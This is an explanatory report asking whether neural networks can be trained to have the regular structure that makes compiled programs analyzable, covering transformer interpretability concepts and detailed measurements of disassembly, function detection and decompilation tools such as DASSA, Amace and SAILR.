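# Can neural networks be trained to have the regular structure that makes compiled programs analyzable?

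## Background: compiled programs, trained networks and the question

Compiled programs and trained neural networks are both long lists of numbers that a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. Reverse engineering means working out how such an object functions from the object alone. Security analysts have long reverse engineered compiled programs to study malware, find vulnerabilities and maintain old software whose source code is lost. Mechanistic interpretability, the corresponding field for neural networks, is much younger and tries to recover the algorithms that networks carry out. Compiled programs can be analyzed largely because compilers build them in regular ways that an analyst can learn beforehand. Networks produced by ordinary training have few such regularities, and several researchers have tried to train networks that have more.

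### What a compiler discards and what it keeps

A programmer writes source code, which contains named functions and variables, types that mark a value as a whole number or a piece of text, loops, and comments for other programmers. A compiler such as GCC or Clang translates the source code into machine code, the basic instructions that a processor executes. The resulting file is called a binary. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) divides this translation into stages. The compiler checks the source, rewrites it in an intermediate form, optimizes that form, generates machine instructions from it, and links the pieces into one executable file.

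A processor doesn't use much of what makes source code readable. Names, comments and most type information disappear or survive only in part, as Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, which covers 405 studies. Loops become jumps between instructions. A field in a data structure, such as the height in an image record, becomes a fixed distance from a starting address. Optimization further obscures the structure of the source. Inlining, for example, copies the body of one function into another that calls it, so a single function in the binary can contain code from several functions in the source. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) has to account for this when it matches functions in the binary to functions in the source.

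Vendors commonly strip the binary as well, deleting the table of function names and addresses. In an example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), names like "deadlock_search" are replaced by placeholders like "sub_100390", which record only an address. The analyst must then work out even the boundaries between functions from the machine code.

Analysts use tools to reverse compilation. Disassembly turns the bytes into machine instructions, and decompilation turns the instructions into source-like code with functions, variables and loops. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) shows a small C function beside the version that Ghidra, a free decompiler, produces from its binary. The original function, createDimensions, takes an array, arr, and a number, size. It tries x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, divides size by x to get y, and stops at the first x where x is at least y and x times y equals size. It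 then stores x and y in the array. For a size of 12, it stores 4 and 3. Ghidra's version keeps the division, the comparison, the multiplication and the two stored numbers, but it calls the function FUN_00101140, its arguments param_1 and param_2, and its variables iVar1 and iVar2.

The binary does not record what those numbers are for. A language model that Shypula and colleagues trained to improve on Ghidra's output named the same function get_shape and turned the array into a record with the fields "cols" and "rows". This differs from the source but behaves the same way, because an array of two numbers and a record of two numbers both compile to one store at an address and another four bytes later. Since many source programs can compile to the same binary, decompilation cannot in general recover the original text, but it can produce a readable program with the same behavior.

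Binaries also follow the conventions of the compiler that produced them. A compiler convention is a regularity in compiled code, whether required or merely customary, that an analyst can know in advance. For example, the calling convention specifies where a function's arguments are placed, so an analyst who has never seen FUN_00101140 knows where to look for param_1.

### What a transformer consists of

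Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A language model receives a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that change during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and the input text, so they differ from text to text. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them all in a direction that reduces the prediction error, a procedure called gradient descent.

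*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer architecture in a way that much later work relies on. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total for each token position to which every later layer adds its result. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer.

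An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head takes information from the stream of one token and adds it to the stream of another. Its weights determine which tokens it reads from and what information it moves. An MLP layer processes each token's stream separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through an activation function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and adds the result, multiplied by another set of weights, back to the stream. After the last block, an unembedding converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. Even without any blocks, the embedding and unembedding can do a little prediction, such as making "Obama" likely after "Barack".

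The stream behaves something like a computer's memory, because what one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. Many neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

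### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle. In a language model, a feature might be whether the text is inside a quoted string. A feature can correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many activations. The standard example of a direction, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) repeat in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the one for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

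Whether it makes sense to examine single coordinates depends on the architecture. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them and makes features more likely to align with single neurons. Coordinates that the architecture distinguishes in this way form a privileged basis. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no privileged basis, because rotating it, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change the weights and activations but not the outputs. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to represent something, as a neuron in an MLP layer may.

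Even individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and not because of some subtle likeness between them. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can consider them separately. In large language models, neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare.

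Superposition is the leading explanation. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by representing them as slightly overlapping directions. In a toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them and tolerated some interference, since features that are seldom active together seldom interfere. Superposition also appears in the full-scale network InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron for cars and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

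A circuit is a set of units in a network, together with the connections between them, that carries out one behavior. The car neuron just mentioned belongs to a simple circuit, in which it takes input from window detectors for the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors for the lower part. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a language example from transformers trained on Python code with most weights forced to zero. To close a string correctly, a model must use the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron is active on either mark, and a second is positive on one kind and negative on the other. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines which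 mark the model predicts. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

Researchers test whether a circuit performs a task by ablating units, which means replacing their activity with a constant to see what changes. Gao and colleagues froze every unit outside a circuit they had identified at its average value, and the model still did the task. When they ablated the circuit's own units, performance collapsed. Researchers run such tests because an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it describes what the original network computes. A description that gives the same outputs can still fail to do that.

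### Olah's analogy

Researchers compared neural networks to compiled binaries before anyone worked out the comparison in detail. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) likened weights to compiled instructions and neurons to registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. The fullest version is an informal essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), which sets out the correspondence as a table. This report's version of the table adds a right-hand column with the reason for each pairing.

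| Compiled program | Neural network | Ground for the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters | A fixed list of numbers that determines behavior once something runs it |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | The machinery that does the running; one architecture can run many sets of weights, as one processor runs many binaries |
| Memory | Activations | The state of the computation, different for every input |
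| Variable or memory location | Feature direction or neuron | A piece of that state with a meaning of its own |

Olah argues that nobody can understand a language model by going through its inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about 10^47 different texts of ten tokens. Ordinary programs also have too many inputs to go through, but reverse engineers can understand them because the code is a finite description of what happens on all of them. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but a weight is meaningless until one knows what it connects, just as the instruction y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are.

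So the analyst needs variables. A computer's memory is also a very high-dimensional space, and people can reason about it only because it divides into pieces that they can understand separately. These pieces are often easy to find, since most bytes hold one thing and do not use each bit for something unrelated. In the decompiled createDimensions, for example, the variable iVar2 has lost its name but still holds a single quantity, which counts upward and divides param_2, so a reader can soon relabel it "trial divisor". Olah concludes that the equivalent step for networks is to split the activations into features, and that interpretability depends on this step except in special cases. In transformers without MLP layers, for example, linear algebra lets the analyst describe the operations directly in terms of inputs and outputs.

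Olah therefore ranks coherent variables above modularity, which matters for choosing what kind of regularity to train for. Modularity is the division of a system into parts that interact much within themselves and little with one another. Many people regard it as the key to understanding networks, but Olah thinks it helps only once the variables have been identified. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory did not divide into coherent variables would be far harder. On this view, features would even provide a modularity of their own, because each parameter would connect two understandable things and one could read it in isolation.

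The ranking is an intuition from programming without experimental support, and its last step has since run into difficulty. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes weights that exist only as side effects of superposition as a central obstacle. The 2026 note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained one-layer transformer. Among the direct connections from the token "IN" to the possible next tokens, the largest favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of that connection are perfectly readable, but reading it as an instruction would still be misleading. Good variables therefore seem to be necessary but not sufficient.

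### Where the analogy is weak

A person wrote createDimensions for a purpose, chose to keep the trial divisor in one variable, and gave the text to a compiler whose rules anyone can study. Decompiler researchers can therefore compile source code they already have and check the decompiler's output against it. Of the 116 studies of machine-learning methods that Shimane and colleagues examined most closely, 89 support their claims by matching items against a reference of some kind. A trained network has no source text to serve as the reference, because its weights were found by minimizing prediction error. Two networks that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream have exactly the same error, so that measure doesn't favor the one a person could read.

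Olah says programs tend to have convenient memory layouts because programmers find them easier to think about and hardware handles them more efficiently. Only the hardware reason has a counterpart in a network, the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. Polysemantic neurons show that this doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron. A compiler may also put several variables in one register, but it does so at different times and ensures that no value corrupts another. In superposition, variables share storage simultaneously, which causes some corruption.

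It is also unclear whether trained networks have anything equivalent to variables. Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define and leans toward calling features the independent units into which a representation decomposes. This definition assumes that the representation does decompose, whereas a C program's variables are declared in its source code.

Developers can change the rules of training, however, which gives the comparison its practical interest. They can reward modularity, require weight sparsity (most connection weights are exactly zero) or activation sparsity (only a few units are active on any one input), or restrict the architecture to operations that resemble those of a program. Each constraint raises two questions. The first is how much easier the network becomes to analyze, which depends on whether the constraint gives an analyst something to rely on before looking, as a calling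 convention does, and whether the resulting explanations hold up under ablation. The second is how much performance is lost, or how much extra computation is needed to reach the same performance, which is called the interpretability tax. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits and worse predictions, and they think networks of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

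## Measurements on binaries: finding instructions and functions

A stripped binary doesn't mark where its instructions and functions begin, so an analyst has to find these boundaries first. This step is unnecessary for a transformer, because the architecture fixes which numbers in the weight file belong to which layer and head. Researchers have measured how well tools recover the boundaries in binaries and how much the calling convention helps.

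### Why the bytes are ambiguous

Take a function that receives a number x and returns g(x) + x, where g is another function. A compiler for 64-bit Linux might turn it into these six instructions, 14 bytes in all.

| Offset | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | push rbx | Saves the old value of register rbx on the stack |
| 1 | 48 89 FB | mov rbx, rdi | Copies the argument x from rdi to rbx |
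| 4 | E8 + 4 bytes | call g | Runs g, which leaves its result in rax |
| 9 | 48 01 D8 | add rax, rbx | Adds x to that result |
| 12 | 5B | pop rbx | Puts the old value back in rbx |
| 13 | C3 | ret | Returns to the caller |

The stack is a region of memory where functions keep temporary values. The stack pointer, the register rsp, holds the address of the stack's current end. A push lowers rsp by eight and stores a value at the new address. A pop reads the value back and raises rsp by eight. A call pushes the address to return to, and ret pops it.

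An instruction for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, is between 1 and 15 bytes long, according to *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025), and no marker separates one instruction from the next. A disassembler that starts at the wrong byte therefore often still finds valid instructions. From offset 2, the bytes 89 FB decode as mov ebx, edi, a 32-bit form of the real instruction, and decoding is correct again from the call onward. The error is worse from offset 11, where the byte D8 combines with the next two bytes, 5B and C3, to form a floating-point comparison. The disassembler then misses the pop and the return and continues into the bytes that follow.

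Data is also hard to tell from code, because it sits in the same memory and looks the same. In *Analyzing Bytes*, Nguyen, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one instruction stores the constant C0313131 and the next is a return. The last two bytes of the constant, together with the return, decode as "set eax to zero and return", a working function that nobody wrote. No general procedure can settle every such case, because whether some bytes are code may depend on an address that the program computes only when it runs.

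Function boundaries are no better marked. The processor needs only the address that each call jumps to, so once a vendor has deleted the symbol table, nothing labels offset 0 as the start of a function. The instruction "call g" does show where g begins, but programs also call some functions through addresses held in memory and never call others. *Accurate Disassembly of Complex Binaries Without Use of Compiler Metadata* (Priyadarshan, Nguyen and Sekar, 2023) cites an estimate that about 15% of functions are never called. Functions commonly open with a push, but optimized ones often don't. A push is also weak evidence by itself, because the byte for push rbx or push rbp turns up by chance about once in every 180 bytes of data, by the paper's calculation.

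### Linear sweep and recursive traversal

A linear sweep decodes the code section from start to end, one instruction after another. It misses little, but if a string of text lies between two functions, it decodes the text too and may then start decoding the next function in the middle of an instruction. Recursive traversal starts from an address that must be code, such as the program's entry point, and follows the jumps and calls from there. It stops at a ret, so it doesn't decode the text, but it reaches the next function only if it has found a jump or call that leads there.

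How serious these weaknesses are depends on how often compilers put data among the code. Andriesse, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran nine disassemblers on 981 real compiler-generated binaries for *An In-Depth Analysis of Disassembly on Full-Scale x86/x64 Binaries*. They concluded that researchers had overestimated how common data inside code and overlapping instructions are, and had underestimated how hard it is to find function boundaries.

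Pang, Yu and colleagues, in *SoK*, later tested nine open-source tools, in versions from 2014 to 2020, and two commercial ones. Their 3,788 Linux and Windows binaries came from three compilers at several optimization levels. On Linux, they modified the compilers and the linker to log every instruction, function and jump during the build. They think the earlier study overstated the accuracy of linear sweep because it left out many programs with data in their code, and they found 295 instances of such data in their own set. The tool objdump, which uses linear sweep, recovered at least 99.9% of the instructions on average. But about 15% of the instructions it reported were false on the encryption library OpenSSL, which has a lot of data in its assembly files. The two studies' results are compatible if embedded data is rare overall but common in a few programs, some of which are very important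 for security.

Recursive traversal had the opposite strengths and weaknesses in the same tests. Generally, more than 99.5% of the instructions it reported were real, but in its strict form it missed 49% of the code on average, mostly because it could not determine where jumps and calls through computed addresses lead. It also reported false instructions after calls that never return, such as a call to exit. Nothing after such a call will run, so the compiler may put data or another function there, and a tool that treats the call as returning decodes those bytes as a continuation of the calling function. Failure to recognize non-returning functions caused 40% of the false instructions from the tool Dyninst and 65% of those from Ghidra.

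### Rules and common patterns

Practical tools fill the gaps with further methods. Pang and colleagues read the tools' source code and sorted these methods into 15 algorithms and 29 heuristics. They call a method an algorithm if it relies on something that has to hold, such as the instruction set, the symbols left in the file or the ABI, and a heuristic if it relies on what compiled code usually looks like.

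The difference between the two kinds of method is clearest in how tools find the function main. On Linux, a program's start-up code calls a library routine and passes it the address of main as the first argument. The calling convention puts the first argument in the register rdi, so angr and BAP work out what rdi holds at that call. Radare2 instead searches nearby for the bytes 48 C7 C7, which begin one particular instruction for loading rdi. If a compiler loads rdi in some other way, the byte search fails, but the method angr and BAP use still works.

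Tools need the heuristics, which account for 49% of the instructions and 17% of the function entries that the tools in the study recover. But the heuristics introduce errors, and their results depend on compiler settings. Searching for common function openings has an average precision of 78%, so more than a fifth of the functions it adds are false. With its use of exception-handling records switched off, Ghidra found 97% of function entries in unoptimized Linux binaries but only 48% at O2, a widely used optimization level.

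Learning the patterns from examples does not remove this weakness. BAP uses a learned method, ByteWeight, which found 58% of function entries in the O2 binaries with its ready-made patterns. When Pang and colleagues retrained ByteWeight on their own benchmark binaries, it found 96%. Priyadarshan and colleagues mention another learned method whose accuracy fell from over 90% to 60% on a second dataset. They attribute the drop to an unnoticed bias in its training data.

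*DISA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a newer system, gives its network more information by decoding an instruction at every offset. The transformer-style network is trained to identify which instructions are real and where functions begin. It finds function entries better than earlier learned disassemblers, with the largest gains on obfuscated programs. But such a network learns correlations in its training binaries, and these may not hold for binaries from another compiler.

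### The calling convention as evidence

Compilers must follow the calling convention. On 64-bit Linux, a function must preserve the callee-saved registers (rbx, rbp and r12 to r15) and restore the stack pointer before it returns. This rule applies between a function's start and its return, so an analyst who knows where the function returns can use the rule to test possible starts.

For the six-instruction function, the test works backward from ret. The stack depth at an instruction is the value of rsp at the return minus its value just before that instruction, so the depth at ret is zero. The pop raises rsp by eight, so the depth before it is 8. The depth stays at 8 through the add and the mov, which do not change rsp, and through the call, because g must follow the same convention and return with rsp where it was. The push lowers rsp by eight, so the depth before it is zero.

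The analysis traces the value of rbx at the return backward in the same way. The pop loads that value from the top slot of the stack. The source is still that slot before the add, the call and the mov. The mov overwrites rbx, but this doesn't affect the result because the pop later replaces the value. The push stored the value in the slot, and it is the value rbx held at the beginning.

| If the function started at | Stack depth | Source of rbx's value at the return |
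|---|---|---|
| push rbx | 0 | rbx at the start, by way of the stack |
| mov rbx, rdi | 8 | A stack slot that the function never wrote |
| call g | 8 | The same unwritten slot |
| add rax, rbx | 8 | The same unwritten slot |
| pop rbx | 8 | The same unwritten slot |

A function that started at the mov would soon crash, because its pop would put the return address in rbx and its ret would jump to whatever value came next on the stack. The push is the only possible starting point in this function's body that satisfies the convention.

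The test can rule out possible function starts, but the analyst needs other evidence to choose among those that pass. The ret alone passes, since a function that returns immediately breaks no rule, and a do-nothing padding instruction before the push would pass too. However, the test required no knowledge of g. The convention let the analysis treat the call as a single harmless instruction, which is why an analyst can study a large program one function at a time.

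Priyadarshan and colleagues measured how much such rules help in their disassembler DASSA, which collects everything that might be code and then rejects candidates that definitely break a rule. When DASSA checked only for impossible instructions and jumps, false positives on the GCC-compiled part of the Pang benchmark were 1.84%. Adding the rule about callee-saved registers reduced them to 0.62% and wrongly rejected 0.02% of the real code. Compiled code therefore follows this convention almost without exception, even in a benchmark that includes some handwritten assembly.

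The same rule helped much less on a set of programs that researchers had compiled with data placed inside the code. False positives fell only from 4% to 3.2%, because "instructions" decoded from data seldom touch the registers the rule checks, so they pass by default. A check for uninitialized pointers worked better there and brought the figure to 1.5%. It rejects code that uses a register as an address before anything has put a value in it. Like the earlier rule, it relies on the ABI, which determines which registers hold meaningful values when a function starts.

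DASSA combines these rules with statistics about data. About 30% of the bytes in data are zero, and the other values are fairly evenly distributed. Something resembling a long jump or call to an address inside a four-megabyte program should therefore occur at roughly one position in a thousand in data, so the target of such a jump or call is probably code. The statistical scores alone produced fewer false positives than all the rules together on the GCC benchmark (0.16% against 0.3%), but more on the harder programs with embedded data (2.4% against 1.3%).

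The following table gives the error rates that Priyadarshan and colleagues measured for complete tools. Each error rate is the average of the false-instruction rate and the missed-instruction rate.

| Tool | Programs with data inside the code | GCC-compiled benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dyninst | 14.85% | 13.4% |
| Ghidra, without exception records | 7.39% | 5.01% |
| angr | 5.15% | 0.27% |
| DDisasm | 1.22% | 0.08% |
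| Ghidra, with exception records | 1.04% | 0.29% |
| DASSA | 0.31% | 0.023% |

Nguyen and colleagues draw on these results to put the error rates of standard tools at 5% to 15% with compiler metadata disabled. For function identification, they give 6% to 25%, even on the easier benchmark. They credit static analysis (reasoning about what code would do without running it) with cutting disassembly errors by a factor of 4 to 10 or more in tools such as DASSA and DDisasm. DASSA's improvement is also partly due to its use of statistics.

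### Analyzing every offset at once

Using such analysis to find code is circular, because the analysis requires code as input. DASSA avoids this circularity by analyzing many speculative candidates separately. In the worst case, every one of the n offsets in a binary is a possible function start and each analysis takes time proportional to n, so the total time grows with the square of n.

Amace, a system described in a 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, removes the repetition by decoding an instruction at every offset and joining the results in one superset control-flow graph. A control-flow graph shows which instructions can run after which, and the superset version contains every possible reading of the bytes, real and accidental. The graph stays small because each offset has one node and each node has at most two known successors: the instruction that follows and, for a conditional jump,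 the target.

Mixing real and accidental instructions would ruin an ordinary forward analysis. In the six-instruction function, three nodes lead to the call at offset 4. One is the real mov at offset 1, and the others are accidental decodings at offsets 2 and 3. A forward analysis computes the register state before the call from every node that leads to it, so it would have to merge one correct state with two meaningless ones.

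A backward analysis avoids this because it computes its result for each instruction from that instruction's successors. Whatever runs after a real instruction is also real, so accidental instructions can't affect its result, even though the analysis doesn't know which instructions are real. An accidental instruction can run into a real one, as the decodings at offsets 2 and 3 run into the call, but this affects only the accidental instruction's result.

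The method also has no list of the real return instructions, so it starts from every byte that decodes as a return. It keeps a small, fixed amount of information at each offset and does not repeat earlier steps, so its running time is proportional to the size of the binary. In the experiments, it took about 45 seconds per megabyte of code. The paper estimates from samples that DASSA's forward analysis took about 700 times as long to get results for every offset on the larger datasets.

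A function that ends with a call that never returns, such as a call to exit, doesn't need to restore the stack first, so that path gives a wrong depth at the function's start. To detect such calls, Amace checks whether the bytes after a call pass as the start of a function. If they do, it treats the call as non-returning and discards the path. A majority vote among the remaining paths can handle some of the cases that this check misses.

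Amace's register test wrongly rejects 1% of real function starts and wrongly accepts 17% of all other offsets. DASSA's version wrongly rejects 5% and wrongly accepts 65%. Even at Amace's rate, the test would wrongly accept about 170,000 offsets in a megabyte, far more than the number of functions in it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore apply their tests to DASSA's list of candidate starts, which comes partly from common patterns.

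On that basis, Amace's reported F1 score for function entries is 94%. F1 combines precision, the share of reported items that are real, with recall, the share of real items that are reported. angr also scored 94%, Ghidra scored 76%, and Nucleus, a tool that groups connected blocks of code into functions, scored 95%. When the functions of all binaries were pooled instead of averaging over binaries, Amace scored 95% and Nucleus 92%. For non-returning calls, Amace's F1 was 73%, between Ghidra's 64% and angr's 85%, although the other tools rely mainly on hand-made catalogs of functions that never return. The paper's advance is mainly in speed, with accuracy similar to that of the best existing tools.

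### Call frames

Some binaries contain a list of their own functions, included to support exception handling. In languages such as C++, a function can throw an exception, an error that another function further up the chain of callers handles. To reach that handler, the running program has to undo the stack use of every function in between, which requires the location of each function, its stack depth at each point and where it saved the registers. The ABI for 64-bit Linux and similar systems therefore requires compilers to emit this information as records called call frames. Binaries compiled from C have them too, since some library functions depend on them. The records usually survive stripping because the program may need them while it runs.

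For the six-instruction function, the call frame would contain the start address and the length of 14 bytes. It would also show that the stack is eight bytes deeper after offset 0, with the old rbx saved in those eight bytes, and back to its original level at offset 13. The backward analysis has to infer these same facts. Xu (2020) argued from this requirement, in *Demystify Today's Binary Disassembling and How Modern ABI Makes it Easier*, that the development of ABIs was making disassembly easier.

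*Towards Optimal Use of Exception Handling Information for Function Detection* (Pang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tested how complete the call frame records are. In 1,352 binaries built at four optimization levels, the records alone gave 1,103,832 of 1,105,278 function starts, or 99.87%. Of the 1,446 missing functions, 1,330 were handwritten assembly, where the programmer would have had to write the record by hand. Recursive traversal from the known starts, using only rule-based steps, reduced the number missing to 568 and added no false starts.

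From that point on, heuristics added far more false functions than real ones. Ghidra's method for detecting tail calls found 16 more real functions and 97,339 false ones. Tail calls are calls that the compiler has turned into plain jumps at the end of a function. Angr's linear scan of the remaining gaps found 230 real functions and about 176,000 false ones.

However, call frames can also produce false function starts, because compilers sometimes split a function, move a rarely used part elsewhere, and give each part its own record. Such splits caused all but three of the 34,772 false starts that Pang and colleagues found across 488 binaries. Ghidra and angr accepted them all. The researchers tested whether the jump connecting two such parts could be a tail call to a separate function, which requires the stack to be back at its starting level and the target to respect the calling convention.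 If the jump failed these tests and nothing else referred to the target, they merged the two parts. This reduced the false starts to 2,659, but it also merged 161 real functions into their only callers.

Not every binary has complete call frame records. Priyadarshan and colleagues note that projects such as Chrome disable them because they take up a lot of space, and that about 1% of Firefox's code lacks them. 64-bit Windows programs have a similar structure, which covered at least 70% of functions in preliminary tests by Pang and colleagues.

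## Measurements on binaries: recovering variables, types and control flow

After an analyst has found the functions in a binary, the code inside them still consists of registers, addresses and jumps. A decompiler turns these into typed variables, ifs and loops. It again relies on the calling convention, and on patterns that no standard requires, such as the way a particular compiler translates a loop.

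### Variables

Compilers reuse registers, so one register can hold different variables at different points in a function. In the six-instruction function from the previous section, rbx holds a value belonging to the caller, then x, then the caller's value again. Decompilers separate these uses by giving every assignment its own name, which is called static single assignment form. The rbx that the push saves and the rbx that the mov fills get two unrelated names. The decompiler can then replace names with the expressions they stand for, delete unused names, and merge the rest into a smaller set of variables. For values on the stack, it expresses every access as a distance from the stack pointer's position at the start of the function, and each distance is a candidate variable.

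In the six-instruction function, the decompiler can use the calling convention to identify the argument and the result. It can also drop the push and the pop, which only preserve rbx for the caller. This leaves one line, "return g(a1) + a1".

On longer functions, decompilers tend to produce too many variables. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, looked at local variables that decompiled code writes once and reads once. In a large dataset, 85.9% of them had no counterpart in the source. A decompiler could therefore remove such variables by default, although it would sometimes remove one that was in the source.

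### Types

Decompilers infer types from how the code uses a value. If an instruction reads eight bytes from the address in a register, the register holds a pointer. Signed division suggests a signed number. An argument to a known library function has the type the library declares. When the code copies a value, the decompiler applies these conclusions to the copy too. Abusabha and Hwang also describe systems that run the program and watch its memory, which gives precise evidence but only about the paths taken during that run.

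One example in the taxonomy is a short function that fills in a record with four fields: the start of a buffer, its end, a number called "added" and some flags. Hex-Rays, a widely used commercial decompiler, shows three eight-byte stores at 0, 8 and 16 bytes from the first argument, and a four-byte store at 24. These stores give most of the record's layout, but they don't show that the value at offset 0 is an address, because the function stores that value without using it to access memory. Hex-Rays also shows the function returning its first argument, although the original returns nothing.

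The missing evidence is usually in other functions. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz call this the scattered evidence problem in *Idioms* (2025), since any one function tends to use only some of a record's fields. Wrong types also cause other defects. If the decompiler had the right types, fixed rules would remove six of the 15 top-level kinds of defect in the taxonomy. These six include pointer arithmetic in place of field names and unnecessary type conversions.

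### Control flow

To recover ifs and loops, a decompiler searches the control-flow graph for known patterns. If a block ends in a test and its two branches meet again at a later block, the decompiler writes an if-else. If a block jumps back to an earlier one that every path into the loop must pass through, it writes a loop. It then treats each construct it has found as a single block and repeats the search, so it recovers nested constructs from the inside out. The method requires each construct to have one entry and one exit.

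Take this fragment of a C program:

```
if (a && b) open();
check();
if (b) send();
close();
```

If a and b are both true at the first test, the second test of b is redundant. GCC can avoid it with an optimization called jump threading, which copies check() into the first branch and jumps from there directly to send(). The table shows the graph before and after, treating "a && b" as a single test.

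| Block | Before jump threading | After jump threading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test a && b; go to 2 if true, 3 if false | Unchanged |
| 2 | open(); go to 3 | open(); check(); go to 4 |
| 3 | check(); test b; go to 4 if true, 5 if false | Unchanged |
| 4 | send(); go to 5 | Unchanged |
| 5 | close() | Unchanged |

The graph before jump threading structures cleanly. Block 4 has only one way in, so blocks 3, 4 and 5 form an if, and blocks 1, 2 and 3 form another. After jump threading, block 4 has two ways in, from 2 and from 3, and no arrangement of ifs fits the graph as it stands. The usual solution is to take out the edge from 2 to 4 and write it as a goto, a bare jump to a labeled line:

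```
if (a && b) { open(); check(); goto L; }
check();
if (b) { L: send(); }
close();
```

Some decompilers remove every goto, whatever caused it. DREAM repeats conditions in additional ifs, and rev.ng copies some of the code, so that the output needs only ordinary ifs and loops.

### SAILR: undoing the compiler's steps

Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, object that programmers write gotos too. Version 6.1 of the Linux kernel contains 3,754 of them, often for jumping to shared clean-up code. Removing every goto therefore makes a decompiler's output less like the source. They wanted to remove only the spurious gotos, which the source doesn't contain, so they investigated where those come from.

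They compiled Coreutils, the standard Unix command-line tools, with GCC 9.5 at O2 and decompiled 1,150 functions with Hex-Rays, which produced 3,002 gotos. For each function with a spurious goto, they searched the files that GCC saves between its optimization passes to find the pass that had caused it. They then switched off the responsible optimizations one after another. Jump threading accounted for 881 gotos, and cross jumping, which merges identical pieces of code such as several "return -1" statements, accounted for 719. With seven optimizations off, 602 gotos were left. Because the optimizations interact, how many gotos each one accounts for depends on the order in which they are switched off. About 17% of the spurious gotos come from steps that GCC takes even at O0, its setting for unoptimized code.

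Most of the responsible optimizations either duplicate statements or merge them, and SAILR, the resulting algorithm, reverses both kinds. To reverse duplication, it looks for two equivalent pieces of code in the same region that lead to the same next block, at least one of them by a goto. It merges them and puts back the test that the compiler had skipped. In the fragment above, this would merge the two copies of check() and restore the original program. To reverse merging, SAILR copies the shared statements back to the places that jump to them, up to a limit, so that genuine clean-up gotos can survive.

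SAILR also has separate rules for switch statements that GCC has turned into chains of tests, and for calls that don't return. The C library function `error`, for instance, returns if its first argument is zero and otherwise ends the program, so SAILR checks that argument at every call.

The main benchmark has 7,355 functions from 26 popular Debian Linux packages, compiled with GCC 9.5 at O2. The last two columns of the table give an edit distance, which estimates how many blocks and edges one would have to add or delete to turn the decompiled control-flow graph into that of the source code.

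| | Gotos | Boolean operators | Function calls | Mean distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 6,180 | 53,995 | 0 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 3,980 | 52,558 | 22.64 | 8 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 4,279 | 52,508 | 22.52 | 8 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 4,850 | 53,202 | 25.50 | 7 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 2,685 | 51,167 | 22.64 | 8 |
| DREAM | 0 | 43,661 | 51,204 | 45.99 | 10 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 2,003 | 166,798 | 71.29 | 8 |

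SAILR produced fewer than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays at almost the same distance from the source. DREAM and rev.ng produced no gotos, but DREAM's output had seven times as many Boolean operators as the source, and rev.ng's had three times as many function calls. On the median function, rev.ng did as well as SAILR, which suggests that these problems were concentrated in a minority of complicated functions. Basque and colleagues reimplemented Phoenix, DREAM and rev.ng inside their own decompiler because they couldn't obtain or run the originals, so the comparison of methods is fair, but the original tools may perform differently.

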